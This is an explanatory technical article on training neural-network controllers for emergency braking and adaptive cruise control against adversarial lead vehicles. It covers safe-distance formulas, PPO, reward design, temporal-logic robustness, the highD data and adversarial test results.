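# Adversarial and falsification-based training of learned controllers for emergency braking and adaptive cruise control

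## What do automatic braking and adaptive cruise control do, and how can they be learned?

Automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control are driver-assistance functions that adjust a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Emergency braking is meant only to keep the car from hitting that vehicle. Adaptive cruise control works continuously, holding the speed the driver has set on an open road and slowing to keep a distance behind slower traffic. Engineers usually write the rules for both functions by hand, as formulas that turn distances and speeds into a brake or throttle command. Researchers have also trained neural networks to do these jobs in simulation. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training changes the weights little by little until the function's output scores well on some measure.

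Nobody can tell from a learned controller's weights what it will do in a situation missing from its training, and ordinary traffic contains few emergencies. One response is to train the controller with an adversary driving the car ahead. The adversary is a program that searches for behaviour that makes the controller fail. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, compared controllers trained against two such adversaries with controllers trained on recorded highway traffic. The comparison covered an emergency-braking task and a cruise-control task, which use the same simulator but different rules for scoring the controller's driving.

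### Two cars in one lane

Both tasks involve the same simple problem, in which two cars travel in the same direction along a straight lane. The controller is in the rear car, called the ego vehicle, and the car directly in front is the lead vehicle. The controller sets only the ego vehicle's acceleration, which is negative for braking. It cannot steer or control the lead vehicle.

The difficulty depends mostly on how the lead vehicle drives. In *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026), the lead vehicle keeps a constant speed. The follower has 80 seconds to bring the gap into a target range and must then hold it there until 110 seconds have passed. The run stops early if the gap drops below zero, which means a rear-end collision, or reaches 400 metres. Because the lead vehicle never brakes, only the follower can cause a crash.

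In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the lead vehicle speeds up and slows down throughout the run, following either a recording of a real driver on a German highway or the choices of an adversary. The lane is 600 metres long, and a run lasts at most 20 seconds, divided into 500 steps of 0.04 seconds. Both cars are point masses with a position and a speed. The simulator does not model tyres or brakes, so the commanded acceleration acts on each car directly.

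The braking assistance task (BA) makes two demands of the controller: it must not hit the lead vehicle and it must not drive backwards. The second demand looks odd until one considers the point mass. A command of −5 m/s² slows a moving car, but it pushes a stationary one into reverse, so a controller that keeps braking for a moment too long ends up driving backwards on a highway. The adaptive cruise control task (ACC) keeps both demands and adds two more, to stay at a safe distance and to keep up a desired speed. (Wang and colleagues also write the ban on collisions and reversing as a formal rule, which a program can check against any recorded run.)

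The BA task is therefore broader than emergency braking in a production car, where a human drives and the system brakes when a crash is close. The BA controller sets the acceleration at every step, including during the long stretches when nothing is wrong.

### Safe distance and time headway

Suppose the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can until it stands still. From speed v_l, with maximum deceleration a_max, it travels another v_l²/(2·a_max) metres. The follower, at speed v_f, first covers v_f·δ metres during its reaction delay δ, and then needs v_f²/(2·a_max) metres to stop. It stops in time if the gap at the outset was at least the difference between the two distances:

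s_safe = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2·a_max) + v_f·δ

Wang and colleagues set a_max to 10 m/s² for both cars and δ to 0.3 seconds, a reaction time that earlier work had assumed for automated vehicles. For a follower at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a leader at 20 m/s, the first term is (900 − 400)/20 = 25 metres and the second is 30 × 0.3 = 9 metres, so the safe distance is 34 metres.

Most of that comes from the difference in speed. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, the first term is zero and a gap of 9 metres is enough. If the follower is much slower than the leader, the result is negative (−19 metres for a follower at 20 m/s and a leader at 30 m/s), so the follower can stop in time from any gap.

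The formula depends heavily on the assumption that both cars brake equally well. If the follower could manage only 8 m/s² while the leader managed 10, two cars at 30 m/s would need about 20 metres between them, more than twice the 9 metres the formula gives. A deceleration of 10 m/s² is also demanding, at slightly more than the acceleration of gravity.

Drivers and traffic engineers more often think in seconds than in metres. The time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, which is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present position. A gap of 34 metres at 30 m/s is a headway of 1.13 seconds. For human drivers, *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail towards large gaps, fitted to 1,341 recorded episodes of car following. Its parameters imply a median headway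 of about 1.5 seconds, or 46 metres at 30 m/s. Two cars at equal speed with exactly the safe distance between them have a headway of 0.3 seconds, which equals the reaction delay. A controller can therefore respect the safe distance of Wang and colleagues while following about five times as closely as the median driver in those recordings. This safe distance is the minimum at which braking can still prevent a collision, and driving that close would not be comfortable.

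Many learned cruise controllers aim at a headway instead. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) computes the desired spacing as the desired time gap multiplied by speed, plus a fixed standstill distance, and lowers the controller's score the further its speed is from the one that fits the current gap. With illustrative values of 1.5 seconds and 2 metres, the spacing at 30 m/s would be 47 metres. The choice of time gap is partly a matter of taste. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) imitates different drivers by using small time gaps for those who follow closely and large ones for cautious drivers, and warns that large gaps reduce road capacity.

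### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error, using a numerical score instead of instructions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) sets out the standard terms, which apply readily to car following. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the gap between the two cars and their motion. The *action* is what the controller chooses, here an acceleration. After each action, the simulator moves both cars forward by one time step and returns a *reward*, a number that is higher for better outcomes. An *episode* is one run from the starting positions to a crash or the time limit. The *policy* is the controller itself, the function that turns a state into an action.

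Training aims at the sum of rewards still to come, the *return*, and not at the next reward alone. Later rewards usually count for less. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γ·R_{t+2} + γ²·R_{t+3} + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a penalty of −1 50 steps ahead (two seconds in this simulator) counts as about −0.6 now. The penalty for a crash therefore also counts against actions taken earlier, when braking would still have helped.

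The *value function* gives the average return that a policy can expect from a given state onwards. A car that is 3 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s is certain to hit it, because even if the leader holds its speed, braking at 10 m/s² uses up 5 metres of gap before the speeds match. A good value function assigns that state a low value before the collision happens. Nobody knows the true value function for a problem like this, so a second learned function estimates it alongside the policy.

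Wang and colleagues use one network for both the policy and the value estimate. It has two hidden layers of 64 units each, which by a simple count gives roughly 4,700 adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards. During training, the policy draws its acceleration from a probability distribution, so it tries actions that it would otherwise never take. In the tests the randomness is off, so the same state always leads to the same acceleration.

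### Proximal policy optimization

Wang and colleagues adjust the weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of many algorithms for doing so. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a simpler replacement for an earlier method that kept each update within a strict limit. PPO alternates between driving and learning. The current policy first drives for a batch of steps. For each step, the algorithm then estimates the *advantage* Â of the chosen action, which is how much better the outcome was than the value function had predicted. In its simplest form, for a single step, the advantage is the reward received, plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the present state. The algorithm then changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative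 advantage less probable.

The danger lies in changing too much at once. A batch is a small sample of driving, and a policy that shifts a long way on the strength of it can end up much worse than before. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between the probability that the new policy gives to an action and the probability that the old policy gave it, and maximises the average over the batch of

min( ρ·Â , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

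where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose that braking hard in some state had an advantage of +1. Raising its probability by 20 per cent lifts this term from 1 to 1.2, but raising it by 50 per cent still yields only 1.2, so there is nothing to gain from going further. For an action with an advantage of −1 the gain likewise stops once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. If the update makes that bad action 50 per cent more probable, however, the minimum picks out the unclipped value of −1.5, and the mistake counts in full. The clipping thus caps the credit for improvement and leaves the cost of deterioration uncapped.

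Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without it.

Clipping helps keep learning stable, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that it provides no safety guarantee and limits only the incentive to change the ratio, not the ratio itself. OpenAI's tutorial *Proximal Policy Optimization* adds that a new policy can still end up too far from the old one, so OpenAI's code stops an update early when the two differ by more than a set amount. The tutorial also notes that the policy becomes less random during training and may settle on a mediocre solution. Wang and colleagues used the default settings of a public PPO implementation for all their controllers, without tuning them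 for driving, so that differences in tuning would not affect their comparison of training methods.

### Copying a driver instead

A network can also learn to drive without any reward by copying an expert, which is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a computer records each state and the expert's action while the expert drives. Training then reduces the average squared difference between the network's acceleration and the expert's. Santana counts ALVINN and a later NVIDIA system, both of which drove from camera images, among the earliest and most influential uses of the idea.

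In imitation learning, small errors compound. A competent driver seldom gets within 3 metres of the car ahead at speed, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do there. A network that copies the driver imperfectly may drift into such a state, choose badly because it has seen few examples, and drift further. One remedy, dataset aggregation (DAgger), lets the network drive and then asks the expert what the right action would have been in the states it reached. This works only while an expert is available to answer.

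Reinforcement learning suffers less from this problem because an unfinished policy makes plenty of mistakes during training, and each one affects its score. But PPO learns only from what the current policy has just done in the scenarios the simulator has just produced. If the lead vehicle never brakes to a standstill in training, the policy gets no experience of following one that does. Wang and colleagues use recordings of human drivers to control the lead vehicle's motion, not as examples for the ego vehicle to imitate.

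### Inputs and rewards

The policy of Wang and colleagues receives five numbers at each step:

- the gap to the lead vehicle, in metres
- the ego vehicle's speed minus the lead vehicle's speed
- the ego vehicle's speed
- the lead vehicle's acceleration
- the ego vehicle's acceleration

Wang and colleagues chose the inputs so that the gap and the two speed terms are enough to work out whether the ego vehicle is within the safe distance. The lead vehicle's acceleration signals braking before the speeds have had time to diverge. All five inputs come directly from the simulator, so they contain no camera or radar errors.

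The BA reward is −1 if the ego vehicle collides or drives backwards, which also ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. Ignoring discounting, an episode's return is therefore either −1 or 0, and the value of a state is minus the probability that the policy will fail from there. This gives training a clear target, but the reward is sparse because it provides no signal that a collision is approaching until it happens.

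The score also leaves out a good deal, such as whether the follower blocks a highway. Every episode begins with at least the safe distance between the cars, so a follower that immediately brakes fully and stays stopped never hits the lead vehicle. It therefore scores a perfect 0 and, strictly, fulfills the BA task.

The ACC reward closes this loophole with two graded penalties. Its cases apply in order, so that only the first one that fits a step counts, with s for the gap:

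- −1 for a collision or for driving backwards
- −0.1·exp(−5·s/s_safe) if the gap is shorter than the safe distance
- −0.05·exp(−5·v_ego/v_lead) if the ego vehicle is slower than the lead vehicle
- 0 otherwise

In the earlier example, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, the lead vehicle travels at 20 m/s and the safe distance is 34 metres. If the gap is 17 metres, it is half the safe distance, so the penalty is −0.1·exp(−2.5), or about −0.008 for that step. The penalty for slowness does not apply because the ego vehicle is faster. The table gives the reward for this state and some others.

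| Ego speed (m/s) | Lead speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | BA reward per step | ACC reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 17 | 0 | −0.008 |
| 30 | 20 | 3.4 | 0 | −0.061 |
| 15 | 20 | 50 | 0 | −0.001 |
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 0 | −0.05 |
| any | any | 0 (collision) | −1 | −1 |

Because of the exponential, the penalty for a short gap is very small near the edge of the safe distance and grows steeply as the cars get close. In the third row, the ego vehicle is 3.4 metres behind another car and closing at 10 m/s, and the crash is already unavoidable. The BA reward is still 0 at that step, but the ACC reward has been falling since the gap went below 34 metres. Wang and colleagues found the coefficients by trying a grid of values, and report that the exponential terms improved the controller considerably.

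The "desired speed" in the cruise-control task is the speed of the lead vehicle. The reward does not include a driver's set speed, and it does not penalize a follower for going faster than the leader outside the safe distance. It also has no term for comfort. Collision penalties and speed terms are among the most common rewards catalogued in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which also lists penalties for abrupt changes of throttle or steering. A policy trained on the reward of Wang and colleagues can alternate between full throttle and hard braking without penalty, provided that it keeps its distance and does not fall behind.

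Small penalties also add up over 500 steps. Two cars at 20 m/s have a safe distance of 6 metres, and a follower that stays 3 metres behind the leader loses about 0.008 per step. After five seconds its total loss equals the penalty for a collision, and after the full 20 seconds it is about four times as large. Without discounting, the ACC reward is therefore lower for a long spell of tailgating than for an early crash, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, an immediate crash scores slightly worse, at −1 against about −0.8 for the 20 seconds of tailgating. A policy that keeps its distance and matches the leader's speed scores 0, which is better than either, so this need not mislead a policy that has learned the task well. It could matter more early in training, when the policy can't yet do either of those things.

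## What counts as a safety violation, and how is it measured?

A reward adds up over a run, so many small faults can total as much as one large one. With the ACC reward, 20 seconds of close following can incur a larger penalty than a crash. A specification is a rule that a whole run either satisfies or breaks, and the policy cannot undo a breach later in the run. Wang and colleagues train their BA and ACC policies on different rewards but check both against the same specification, which forbids collisions and driving backwards. The close-following run therefore satisfies the specification, while the run with a crash breaks it. The BA reward nearly matches this specification, but the ACC reward also penalises driving that the specification allows.

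Wang and colleagues argue for a separate rule because some traffic laws depend on the order of events. Their example is the ban on overtaking on the right except in congested traffic, which is awkward to express as a score for each moment but easy to express as a logical formula. The rule in their experiments doesn't depend on the order of events, so the example supports the method in general more than this use of it.

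### Rules in metric temporal logic

Wang and colleagues write the rule in metric temporal logic (MTL), a formal language for statements about what must hold during a run, and when. Its smallest parts are propositions that are true or false at each moment, such as "the gap is under 10 metres". Four operators combine them:

- **Not** (¬). "¬collision" is true at every moment when the cars are not in contact.
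- **Or** (∨). "The gap exceeds 30 metres ∨ the ego vehicle is braking" is true when at least one half is.
- **Until** (U), with an optional time window. "The ego vehicle brakes U the gap exceeds 30 metres", with a window of three seconds, requires the gap to pass 30 metres within three seconds and the braking to last until it does.
- **Globally** (□). "□ the speed is below 36 m/s" requires the speed to stay below that limit for the whole run.

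Other expressions can be defined from these. "A and B" (written A ∧ B) means "not (not A or not B)". "If A, then B" means "not A, or B". "Eventually A" means that A becomes true at some point, with no condition on what happens before. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), formal traffic rules mostly use "always", while descriptions of dangerous disturbances rely on "eventually" and "until".

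The rule for both driving tasks is of the "always" kind:

□(¬collision ∧ ¬reverse)

This rule sets no time window or safe distance, so a follower that spends the whole run one metre behind the lead vehicle satisfies it. Other researchers include a safe distance. *SanDRA* (2025) formalises the German road code's requirement to stay far enough back to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, so a driver breaks that rule as soon as the gap is too short, even without a crash.

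### The robustness value

A yes-or-no verdict is of little help to a program that looks for failures. If it tries a hundred scenarios and the car survives them all, it can't tell which came closest to a crash. The robustness value supplies that information as a number, positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run breaks it. The calculation starts with the propositions and works outwards:

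- For a proposition, the value is the distance from the current state to the edge of the region where the proposition is true. It is positive inside the region and negative outside.
- For "not A", it is the value of A with the sign reversed.
- For "A or B", it is the larger of the two values.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller, which follows from the rules for "not" and "or".
- For "globally A", it is the smallest value that A takes at any time in the run.

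To compute the value of "A until B", one first takes, for each moment in the time window, the smaller of B's value at that moment and A's lowest value before it. One then takes the largest of these results.

With a gap of 14 metres, the state is 14 metres outside the region of collisions, so "collision" has the value −14 and "not collision" has the value 14. By the same reasoning, "not reverse" has the ego vehicle's speed as its value. The robustness of the whole rule is then

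ε = the minimum, over all times t, of min(gap(t), ego speed(t))

In an invented run, both cars start at 12 m/s, 14 metres apart. The lead car brakes to 2 m/s and then speeds up again, and the follower reacts one second late. The table shows the calculation twice, first with speed in metres per second and then in kilometres per hour.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Ego speed (m/s) | Smaller number | Ego speed (km/h) | Smaller number |
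|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 43.2 | 14 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 43.2 | 11 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 25.2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7.2 | 4 |

The robustness value is the lowest entry in the column of smaller numbers, which is 2 in the first version and 3 in the second. Both are positive, so the run satisfies the rule. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) explains that if the value is exactly zero, the smallest disturbance could make the run either satisfy or violate the rule.

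Robustness is useful for searching because it changes gradually. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026), which uses a closely related logic, states that a small change in the run produces only a small change in robustness if the distances behind the propositions vary smoothly enough with the state. A falsification program can therefore look for a violation by lowering the robustness value step by step.

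### How the units steer the search

Both versions of the table describe the same drive, but speed determines the value in one and the gap determines it in the other. Wang and colleagues do not say how they scaled metres against metres per second, so the consequences described here are an inference from the definitions, not one of their findings.

Suppose that the smallest gap in a run is 3 metres, the lowest speed is 2 m/s, and the value is the smaller of the two numbers. A braking pattern that shrinks the gap to 2.5 metres brings the cars closer to a collision but leaves the value at 2, so the search registers no progress. A pattern that lowers the minimum speed to 1 m/s and leaves the gap at 3 metres reduces the value to 1, so the search moves towards a car that slows to a halt and reverses. With speed in kilometres per hour, the first change lowers the value from 3 to 2.5 and the second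 leaves it at 3, so the search moves towards a collision instead. The units can't turn a safe run into a violation, because they don't affect the sign of the value, but they can affect which of the two failures the search moves towards.

Standstill causes another problem, which changing the units does not fix. If "reverse" means a speed below zero, a stationary car scores zero on that half of the rule. A follower that stops 20 metres behind a stationary vehicle and one that stops half a metre behind it both get a robustness of exactly 0, although the second came much closer to a crash.

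Falsification researchers call the first difficulty the scale problem. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, measured its effect on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. One rule required the car's speed and its engine speed to stay below set limits at all times. They multiplied the car's speed and its limit by different powers of ten, which changed neither the simulated car nor the meaning of the rule, and ran an established falsification tool 30 times at each scale. For two versions of the rule, the tool found a violation in all 30 attempts when they divided the speed by 100, and in none when they multiplied it by ten.

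Zhang and colleagues avoid the scale problem by targeting one half of the rule at a time. On the same two versions, their method succeeded in at least 26 of 30 attempts at every scale. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) lets testers combine the parts additively instead of taking the minimum, so a change in either part usually shows in the result. That helps with masked progress, but Zhang and colleagues point out that using sums and products does not solve the scale problem. In a sum, a quantity in the thousands still outweighs one in the tens.

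### What the studies count

Wang and colleagues report the share of test scenarios that end in a collision and the share that end in reversing. They use 28,037 scenarios with recorded lead vehicles and the same number with random ones, and average the results over policies from several training runs. Because either event ends the scenario, the two shares add up to the violation rate for the formal rule.

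They also count the time steps in which the ego vehicle is closer than the safe distance. These steps do not break the rule. The count measures exposure to danger, and one long period of close following can add hundreds of steps to it without any contact.

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden of the University of Surrey train a neural network to drive the lead vehicle so that the vehicle behind, driven by an already trained controller, runs into it. They record the smallest time headway in each episode and the number of collisions in a training run of 2,500 episodes.

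| Measure | Unit of observation | What controls the lead vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or reversing rate (Wang and colleagues) | Scenario of up to 20 seconds | Recorded or random accelerations |
| Steps below the safe distance (Wang and colleagues) | Step of 0.04 seconds | Recorded or random accelerations |
| Minimum time headway (Kuutti and colleagues) | Episode of up to 5 minutes | An adversary that is still learning |
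| Collisions per adversary training run (Kuutti and colleagues) | 2,500 episodes of up to 5 minutes | An adversary that is still learning |

In these tests, the same percentage of crashes can mean very different crash rates per hour of driving. A 1 per cent crash rate would mean about 280 crashes in at most 156 hours of driving for a test with 28,037 scenarios, but 25 crashes in at most 208 hours for one with 2,500 episodes. Per hour, the first controller would crash roughly 15 times as often.

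A larger obstacle to comparison is that tests produce their scenarios differently. Recorded and random lead vehicles do not respond to the controller's weaknesses, whereas an adversary adapts to them. *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021) tested a controller that had learned to copy the simulator's built-in driver. The controller had no collisions in ordinary simulated traffic and an average of 800 per training run against new adversaries. Dividing 800 by 2,500 gives 32 per cent, but that figure does not estimate how often the controller would crash in any kind of traffic. The first collision came after 245 episodes on average, and an adversary tends to settle on one kind of manoeuvre that works, as Kuutti and colleagues had seen in their earlier tests. Many of the 800 collisions may therefore expose the same weakness. A count of zero may mean either that the controller is robust or that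 the adversary learned badly.

The minimum time headway registers near misses, but it does not account for the difference in speed between the two vehicles. At 30 m/s with a gap of 15 metres, the headway is 0.5 seconds whatever the lead vehicle's speed. That gap is longer than the safe distance if the lead vehicle is also travelling at 30 m/s, but less than half the safe distance if the lead vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s. The headway can also be misleadingly high at very low speed. A car moving at 0.5 m/s one metre behind another has a headway of two seconds.

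### Which collisions count against the controller

An adversary with no limits could start a scenario one metre ahead of a fast-moving follower and brake fully. Every controller would crash, so the result would not show how well any of them drives. Kuutti and colleagues object to earlier adversarial tests for this reason. In one, the adversary drove into the tested car from behind at high speed, and in another, the simulated pedestrians were mostly to blame for the collisions. If the adversary is directly in front, the follower is normally at fault for a collision, but the collision should count as a violation only if the follower had a fair chance to stop.

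Wang and colleagues ensure that chance mainly through the starting position. The lead vehicle begins at least the safe distance ahead and can brake no harder than the follower, so a follower that brakes fully within the assumed reaction delay will stop in time. If the follower later gets too close to stop, its own earlier driving is the cause. Reversing is always the controller's fault, because the lead vehicle cannot force the follower to back up.

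This protection may have a gap, because Wang and colleagues mention no lower limit on the lead vehicle's speed. In a point-mass model, a lead vehicle that kept decelerating after it stopped would reverse towards the follower, which the safe-distance formula does not cover. A simulator can prevent this by not letting the speed fall below zero.

The Surrey group limits the lead vehicle's acceleration to between −6 and 2 m/s² and keeps its speed within a set range, but states no minimum starting gap. The 2020 tests used four speed ranges, with minimums of 12 or 17 m/s and maximums of 30 or 35 m/s. For *ARC*, Kuutti and colleagues kept the range from 12 to 30 m/s, which had produced the most collisions. They say the limits ensure that "all collisions are preventable".

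That claim needs checking, because the road in their simulator can be slippery. The friction coefficient varies from 0.4 to 1.0, and neither the adversary nor the tested controllers can observe it. At 0.4, a car can brake at only about 3.9 m/s², while the lead vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² if friction does not limit it too. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² down to its minimum of 12 m/s. A follower that reacts after 0.3 seconds and brakes as hard as the surface allows needs a gap of about 20 metres to avoid a collision. The tested controllers aim for a headway of two seconds, or 60 metres at that speed. A controller that keeps to its target therefore has more than enough room, largely because the lead vehicle is not allowed to stop. The limits do not protect a controller that has already closed to 15 metres, but in that case its mistake was letting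 the gap shrink that far.

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, put the restriction into the formula. Their adversary drives ahead of several other cars. It succeeds only if one of those cars eventually comes closer to another than the safe distance while the adversary obeys its own safety rule throughout. A car that brakes late but stops without contact would count as a failure in their test but pass under the rule of Wang and colleagues.

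## Which failures remain after training on ordinary traffic?

Without an adversary, the lead vehicle in training follows a rule-based driver model, hand-written manoeuvres, or recordings of real traffic. If hard braking is rare in that source, the policy trains on few examples of it, and a test built from the same source will seldom reveal the weakness.

A rule-based model such as the intelligent driver model computes a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed. Wang and colleagues used recordings of human drivers for their baseline instead of such a model, because the model's cars all drive alike and a policy could learn to cope with that one style of driving and fail with any other. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* also uses recordings of human drivers. Its follower trains on 1,341 car-following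 events from NGSIM, a set of American traffic recordings from 2005 and 2006.

In *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) point out that NGSIM's highway recordings include no vehicle with an average speed above 75 km/h, and that tracking errors in the raw data create false collisions. Their highD recordings are more accurate and cover faster traffic. Wang and colleagues trained and tested on highD.

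### From drone video to training scenarios

Krajewski and colleagues filmed highways at six sites near Cologne from a drone hovering beside the road. The drone was hardly visible from a passing car, so drivers behaved normally. The 60 recordings last 16.5 hours in total and show 110,000 vehicles. Each covers about 420 metres of road, and a vehicle stays in view for a median of 13.6 seconds. The drone flew only by day in sunny, windless weather, so the data contain no driving in rain or darkness.

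Wang and colleagues turned these recordings into lead vehicles in four steps:

1. They removed every vehicle that changed lanes, which left 97,184 trajectories.
2. They kept the trajectories with at least 250 time steps (10 seconds) and cut each to exactly that length.
3. They took the acceleration signal of each trajectory and appended a copy of it in reverse order, which made 500 steps, or 20 seconds.
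4. They divided the resulting 93,454 signals into 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing.

They lengthened the scenarios because a follower is less likely to get into a critical situation in 13.6 seconds on 420 metres of road. The reversal changes the order of the accelerations but keeps their sign, so a driver who slows from 30 to 27 m/s in the recorded half slows from 27 to 24 m/s in the added half. If the driver is braking at the cut, the braking lasts twice as long, but the strongest deceleration stays the same.

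The simulator takes only the lead vehicle's initial speed and accelerations from the recording. It picks the starting gap at random, from the safe distance up to 40 metres beyond it. For two cars at 30 m/s, the gap is 9 to 49 metres, or a headway of 0.3 to 1.6 seconds.

### Why emergencies are rare in the recordings

The vehicles in highD drove a total of about 45,000 kilometres, roughly as far as three or four motorists drive in a year. Krajewski and colleagues found critical manoeuvres, in which a vehicle came too close to the one ahead or closed in on it too fast. Most of these resulted from tailgating and risky lane changes. A single-lane simulator cannot reproduce the lane changes, and any tailgating at the start of a scenario comes from the randomly chosen gap, not from the recorded drivers.

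In *The ConScenD Dataset*, Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021) searched highD for situations that a United Nations regulation requires in tests of automated lane-keeping systems. They found no accidents, hardly any stationary vehicles and no lead vehicle that braked to a stop. In scenarios where the follower started below 70 km/h, the lead vehicle braked harder than 2 m/s² only 38 times. The strongest deceleration was 3.3 m/s², while the regulation specifies 6 m/s².

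These figures somewhat understate the hard braking in highD because Tenbrock and colleagues counted only manoeuvres that began and ended in view of the camera. The data also contain little slow traffic. At higher speeds, highD contains decelerations above 6 m/s², but it has no example of the full braking to a standstill that the safe-distance formula assumes. Policies trained on mild traffic can still collide in mild traffic. The BA policies that Wang and colleagues trained without an adversary collided in 4.59 per cent of the highD test scenarios.

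### Two policies with clean test records

For their 2020 adversarial tests, Kuutti and colleagues used two car-following policies from their earlier work. Both policies control the accelerator and brake pedals of a car in CarMaker, a commercial simulator that models vehicle dynamics in detail. Both are meant to keep a two-second headway, but they were trained in largely different ways.

*Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) trained its imitation policy on two hours of driving by CarMaker's built-in rule-based driver. The data contained no emergency braking. The road was always dry, the lead vehicle drove at 17 to 30 m/s, and its acceleration stayed between −2 and 2 m/s².

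*End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Longitudinal Control Using Advantage Actor Critic* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) gave its reinforcement learning policy far more experience, training it for over 200 simulated hours on roads that ranged from dry to slippery. About once an hour, the lead vehicle made an emergency manoeuvre, braking at 3 to 6 m/s². Collisions were rare, so the training program stored the runs that ended in a collision in a separate "trauma memory" and replayed them so that the policy would keep learning from them.

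Each policy then drove for 10 hours behind a lead vehicle that performed hand-written manoeuvres with random settings, including about one emergency braking an hour. CarMaker's built-in driver also took a 10-hour test.

| Result over 10 hours | Imitation policy | Reinforcement learning policy | Built-in driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest gap (m) | 23.8 | 7.8 | 10.7 |
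| Smallest headway (s) | 1.74 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Mean headway (s) | 1.99 | 2.01 | 2.55 |

On these results, the imitation policy looks the safest of the three. It never came as close to the lead vehicle as the driver it had learned to copy did. The test could also detect a bad policy. A much smaller network, trained on the same two hours of data, crashed six times in 10 hours because it started to accelerate when the lead vehicle made an emergency stop or slowed sharply.

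### A lead car trained to cause collisions

Kuutti and colleagues next replaced the hand-written manoeuvres with a neural network trained with advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses advantages as PPO does but does not clip its updates. Every 0.04 seconds, the network receives the follower's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed and the headway, and sets the lead vehicle's acceleration. The network has no access to the follower's weights, and the follower does not learn during the test.

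The adversary's reward at each step is 1 divided by the headway, capped at 100, so a headway of two seconds gives 0.5 and a headway of half a second gives 2. Collisions add no separate bonus. The lead vehicle's acceleration stays between −6 and 2 m/s². Kuutti and colleagues trained five adversaries for each policy in each of the four speed ranges. Each adversary trained for 2,500 episodes, for a total of 100,000 episodes and over 8,000 simulated hours.

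| Lead vehicle's speed range (m/s) | Imitation: collisions per run | Imitation: episodes to first collision | Reinforcement learning: collisions per run | Reinforcement learning: episodes to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 | 486.6 | 563 | 0 | none found |
| 12–30 | 799.6 | 245 | 0 | none found |
| 17–35 | 315.2 | 1,031 | 1.2 | 2,451 |
| 12–35 | 644.0 | 579 | 2.0 | 922 |

Over all runs, the imitation policy collided 11,227 times and the reinforcement learning policy 16 times. The imitation policy collided almost 500 times per run even within the speed range of its training data, so unfamiliar speeds do not explain its total. However, the braking was unfamiliar, with decelerations up to three times the strongest in that data.

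The imitation policy had many more collisions when the lead vehicle could slow to 12 m/s instead of 17 m/s, and fewer when the lead vehicle's top speed was raised to 35 m/s. The reinforcement learning policy collided only in the two ranges with that higher top speed. Kuutti and colleagues describe speeds outside 17 to 30 m/s as new to both policies, but according to their 2019 paper, the reinforcement learning policy had trained behind lead vehicles travelling at up to 40 m/s. Its collisions in the 17–35 m/s range therefore happened at speeds covered in its training.

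The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. In the 17–35 range, the first collision with the reinforcement learning policy came after 2,451 of 2,500 episodes on average. If training had stopped 100 episodes earlier, that row might also have shown few collisions or none. Longer training might have revealed collisions in the other two ranges.

### Accelerating towards a braking car

Kuutti and colleagues examined collisions from two adversaries trained against the imitation policy in the 17–30 range. One adversary repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was approaching under strong acceleration, then braked as hard as it could. The other slowed until both cars were at low speed, accelerated to its maximum, waited for the follower to come after it, and then braked.

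Both manoeuvres exploit the same flaw. When the headway is above two seconds, the imitation policy accelerates to reduce it to the target, even when the lead vehicle is already braking and the follower is much faster.

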